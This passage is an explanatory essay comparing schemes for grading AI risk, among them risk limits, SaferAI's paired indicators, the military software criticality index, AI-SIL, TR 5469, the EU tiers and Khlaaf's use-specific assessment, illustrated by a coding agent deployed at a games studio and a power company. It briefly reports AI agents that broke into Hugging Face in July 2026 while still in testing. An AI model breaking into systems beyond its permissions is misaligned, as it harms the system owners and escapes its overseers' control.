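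Estimating the risk of each new model directly is difficult because there have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on modelling and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues consider the results of capability tests much less uncertain than risk estimates.

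They also don't want the risk limit alone to determine the capability threshold. A company might keep a threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability is very useful or the estimates look unreliable. Instead of having to tighten the threshold, a company that exceeds the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Starting from risk makes companies consider how likely a catastrophe is. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to one and have paid less attention to its likelihood. This can make thresholds too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse an ability can't get access to the model. A risk limit stated in deaths or dollars also lets a company check that its thresholds for hacking and biology allow similar amounts of risk.

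The main weakness is that setting the threshold still relies on doubtful numbers. If 200 groups would attempt the attack instead of 20, the agent could be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by only 1 in 2 million, so a weaker ability should trigger the safeguards. Someone who reads only the finished threshold can't see that it depends on this guess. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for a company to influence the total.

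Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit, because the yearly probability they accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### A target for the safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, adds a measure of how well the safeguards must work. A *key risk indicator* measures a proxy for risk, usually an ability of the model, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards perform. When the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a matching one.

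Any two of tolerable risk, the model's ability and the performance of its safeguards therefore determine the third. Suppose the developer of the coding agent accepts a 1% yearly chance that criminals will use it to cause $500 million of damage. If the chance would be 20% without safeguards, the safeguards must remove 95% of the risk. If a more capable version would raise the chance without safeguards to 50%, they must remove 98%. A developer whose best safeguards remove only 95% should not build that version yet.

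Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in that position. Few safeguards exist against the worst outcomes, so a model's ability is the main thing a developer can adjust. If the safeguards fall short of their target, development has to stop until they meet it.

The developer also needs a test score that corresponds to a given amount of risk. Campos and colleagues suggest a structured survey of experts, who could be asked, for example, which hacking task a model would have to manage to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malicious software into a large US company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a test built from such tasks would have a clearer meaning than scores on an ordinary benchmark. In their own fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, needs the third of RAND's five grades of security against theft.

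This scheme comes closest to combining the two kinds of level. The risk indicator acts as a capability threshold, and the control indicator resembles the probability of failure that a SIL specifies. Developers would monitor both indicators during training and after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has since used the two kinds of indicator to assess what developers publish.

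Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control target keeps risk below the tolerance. In the example, the 95% would be only as reliable as the 20% it came from. They still prefer developers to state a tolerance, because a developer that chooses safeguards without one has accepted some level of risk that outsiders can't see.

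### How much does the software control?

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, combines severity with probability for hardware, but for software it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. The standard's reason, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, is that nobody can estimate software's reliability in the same way as hardware's.

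The result is a *software criticality index* from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Control the software has | Catastrophic harm | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in before the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: a person or separate safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: other independent protections would also have to fail | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
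| Influential: people use its information to make decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the power company, the coding agent acts alone and a blackout could kill people, so its index is 1. An index of 1 means engineers must analyse the agent's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Giving an operator ten minutes to cancel each change makes the agent semi-autonomous, but the index stays at 1. If a blackout would also require independent equipment to fail, the index is 2. If the agent only advises the operators, the index is 3. At the games studio, the index is 5.

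The developer's capability tier would be the same in all these cases. The power company can see from the military index, but not from the tier, that it could make the system safer by giving the agent less to do.

The index works poorly for the intruder, however. If the agent only explains how to break into a computer and the intruder does the rest, the agent counts as "influential" at most, and its index is no stricter than 3 even if the attack kills thousands. The committee had weapons and vehicles in mind, and in those systems software that only informs people is usually less dangerous.

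The required work also suits ordinary programs better than neural networks. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers could read all of the coding agent's code without discovering when it will make a dangerous change. In 2022, Khlaaf and several co-authors adapted the standard for models that write code and added new categories of harm, including discrimination. Khlaaf later judged that their list of places to look for hazards was too general to guide a systematic search.

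MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012 and is still in force. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. In 2024 a working group was reviewing 62 gaps in the standard for a possible successor.

Toh and Jain instead include control in a capability scheme. Their access tiers use an autonomy scale that runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. The coding agent would be at level 2 at the studio, because it carries out several steps with a person checking, and at level 3 at the power company, because it has lasting authority to act there. Level 3 pushes a system towards the most restricted tier even if its other abilities would put it in the middle one. The weakness is that the developer has to know how much authority each customer will give the agent.

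### How hard is the technology to assure?

Two systems can control the same equipment but differ in how hard it is to show that they are safe. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) therefore combines the SIL of the function with the complexity of the task, judged by how varied the inputs are and how much the correct output is open to choice. The resulting *AI-SIL* determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the AI.

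A program that reads one temperature sensor and decides whether to open a valve has a simple task. The coding agent's task is very complex, because its inputs can include any program and any written request, and thousands of different changes might be correct. If its work at the power company had a SIL, the AI-SIL would require much more rigour for the agent than for the valve program at the same SIL. The studio has no safety function, so there is no SIL to start from.

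It is hard to know which techniques belong at each level, and a stricter level doesn't help the power company if nobody knows how to meet it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers a similar idea, which is to add tables of AI techniques for each SIL to the standards. These techniques should work as well for AI as the existing ones do for programmed software, but the paper expresses doubt that AI can meet SIL targets in practice.

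ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international guidance on AI in safety systems that India adopted, includes this problem in its grading. It grades a system by how the system uses AI and by which of three technology classes the AI belongs to. The uses range from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI that cannot affect one. The classes, which also appear in IEC's draft, run from class I, where existing safety standards are enough, to class III, where nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

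How the coding agent is used makes a large difference. If the agent decides when to disconnect a power line, it is part of the safety function. A large language model is probably in class III, so the power company would have no accepted way to show that the function is safe enough. If the agent only helps write the program that disconnects the line, the finished program is ordinary software, and engineers can test and review it by the usual methods, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

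That is useful advice, but the guidance contains little about how much danger a class III system poses, and it is not designed to grade the help an intruder could get. It also describes options instead of setting requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, should set requirements, but it was still partly in draft in April 2026.

### Tiers in public rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to define *systemic risk tiers* for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but may also include a model's propensities and estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as more dangerous.

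For cyberattacks, the coding agent's developer might define one tier for exploiting known flaws and another for breaking into well-defended networks without help. If the agent has reached only the lower tier, the developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. The number of business users can help bring a model under the Act's stricter duties, but the code doesn't require a higher tier as that number grows.

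The code's main weakness is that developers write their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, so two companies could give equally capable agents different grades and both follow the code. It is also voluntary, although following it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

A 2023 proposal from the Future of Life Institute would have given that decision to public authorities. It tied tiers like Anthropic's ASLs to *quantitative safety bounds*, numerical upper limits on the chance of harm, and required authorities to approve those bounds. The developer of the coding agent might have to show that its chance of causing a regional blackout was below 1 in 10,000 a year. Without a convincing calculation, the developer could not release the agent, even if games studios would find it very useful.

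Such a bound would state a limit on risk, which capability tiers don't do. But somebody has to calculate whether the agent meets it, and such calculations can depend heavily on guesses. In the example of the hypothetical misuse classifier, changing one guess changed the required SIL. Supporters could reply that a company that can't bound the risk of a catastrophe shouldn't release the product. That rule is reasonable for the most dangerous models, but applying it widely would amount to a ban, because nobody can yet produce a reliable bound for a frontier model.

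Approval would also be demanding for the authorities. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set risk limits, but warn that regulators may need to estimate the risks themselves, because companies have an incentive to produce low estimates.

### Can anyone grade a model before its use is known?

Khlaaf's argument is an objection to every scheme that grades a model by itself. The likelihood and severity of harm both depend on where people use the system, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risk of all of them. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

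Khlaaf's solution comes from automated driving, where engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a snowy city. For AI, the domain would cover the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the groups that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. Assessors would go through combinations of these, list the hazards, and score each by severity and likelihood. They would then add safeguards and repeat the process until the remaining risk was acceptable.

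The coding agent would need separate assessments for the studio and the power company, and approval for the studio would be very little evidence that the agent is safe for the power company. This is sound engineering, and it would stop a developer from presenting a general test result as evidence that the agent is safe to run a grid. But Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, which is also the hardest part of the other schemes.

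The usual reply is that some decisions can't wait until the uses are known. A developer must decide how well to guard a model's weights before it has any customers, and a thief wouldn't be bound by the conditions in which the model was meant to work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so even a thorough assessment of the games studio would not have covered them.

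Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task first. That isn't necessary, because a developer can test for a few abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere. Koessler and colleagues similarly limit the scope, suggesting that risk limits for developers are most justified where a single event could cause great harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. The developer would then be mainly responsible for managing the risk of the intruder's attack, and the power company for managing the risk of a bad change to the grid.

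*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to connect the two. It calls work on a model's dangerous abilities "upstream" and work on a particular use "downstream", and proposes covering both in one safety case. The developer's evidence about the model would support a wider argument about the system that contains it and the people who use it.

For example, the developer could give the power company its evidence that the coding agent refuses to attack other networks. The power company would add evidence about its own operators, its backup equipment and the agent's mistakes on grid software. Both sets of evidence have to cover the same version of the model, because an update could invalidate the power company's tests.

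The table compares what each scheme counts and how it would treat the coding agent.

| Scheme | Inputs | Different grades for the studio and the power company? | Does it cover the intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds set from a risk limit | Ability; likelihood and severity of harm when setting the threshold | No | Yes |
| SaferAI's paired indicators | Ability, performance of safeguards, tolerable risk | No | Yes |
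| US military software index | Severity, control the software has | Yes | Poorly |
| Tiers of access | Ability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | Yes | Yes, by restricting access |
| AI-SIL | SIL of the function, complexity of the task | Yes | No |
| TR 5469 | How the system uses AI, how far existing methods can assure it | Yes | No |
| EU systemic risk tiers | Ability; optionally propensity and risk estimates | No | Yes |
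| Future of Life Institute's proposal | Tier of the model, approved numerical bound on risk | No | Yes |
| Khlaaf's assessment | Defined use, severity and likelihood of each hazard | Yes | Only if assessors list the attack as a hazard |
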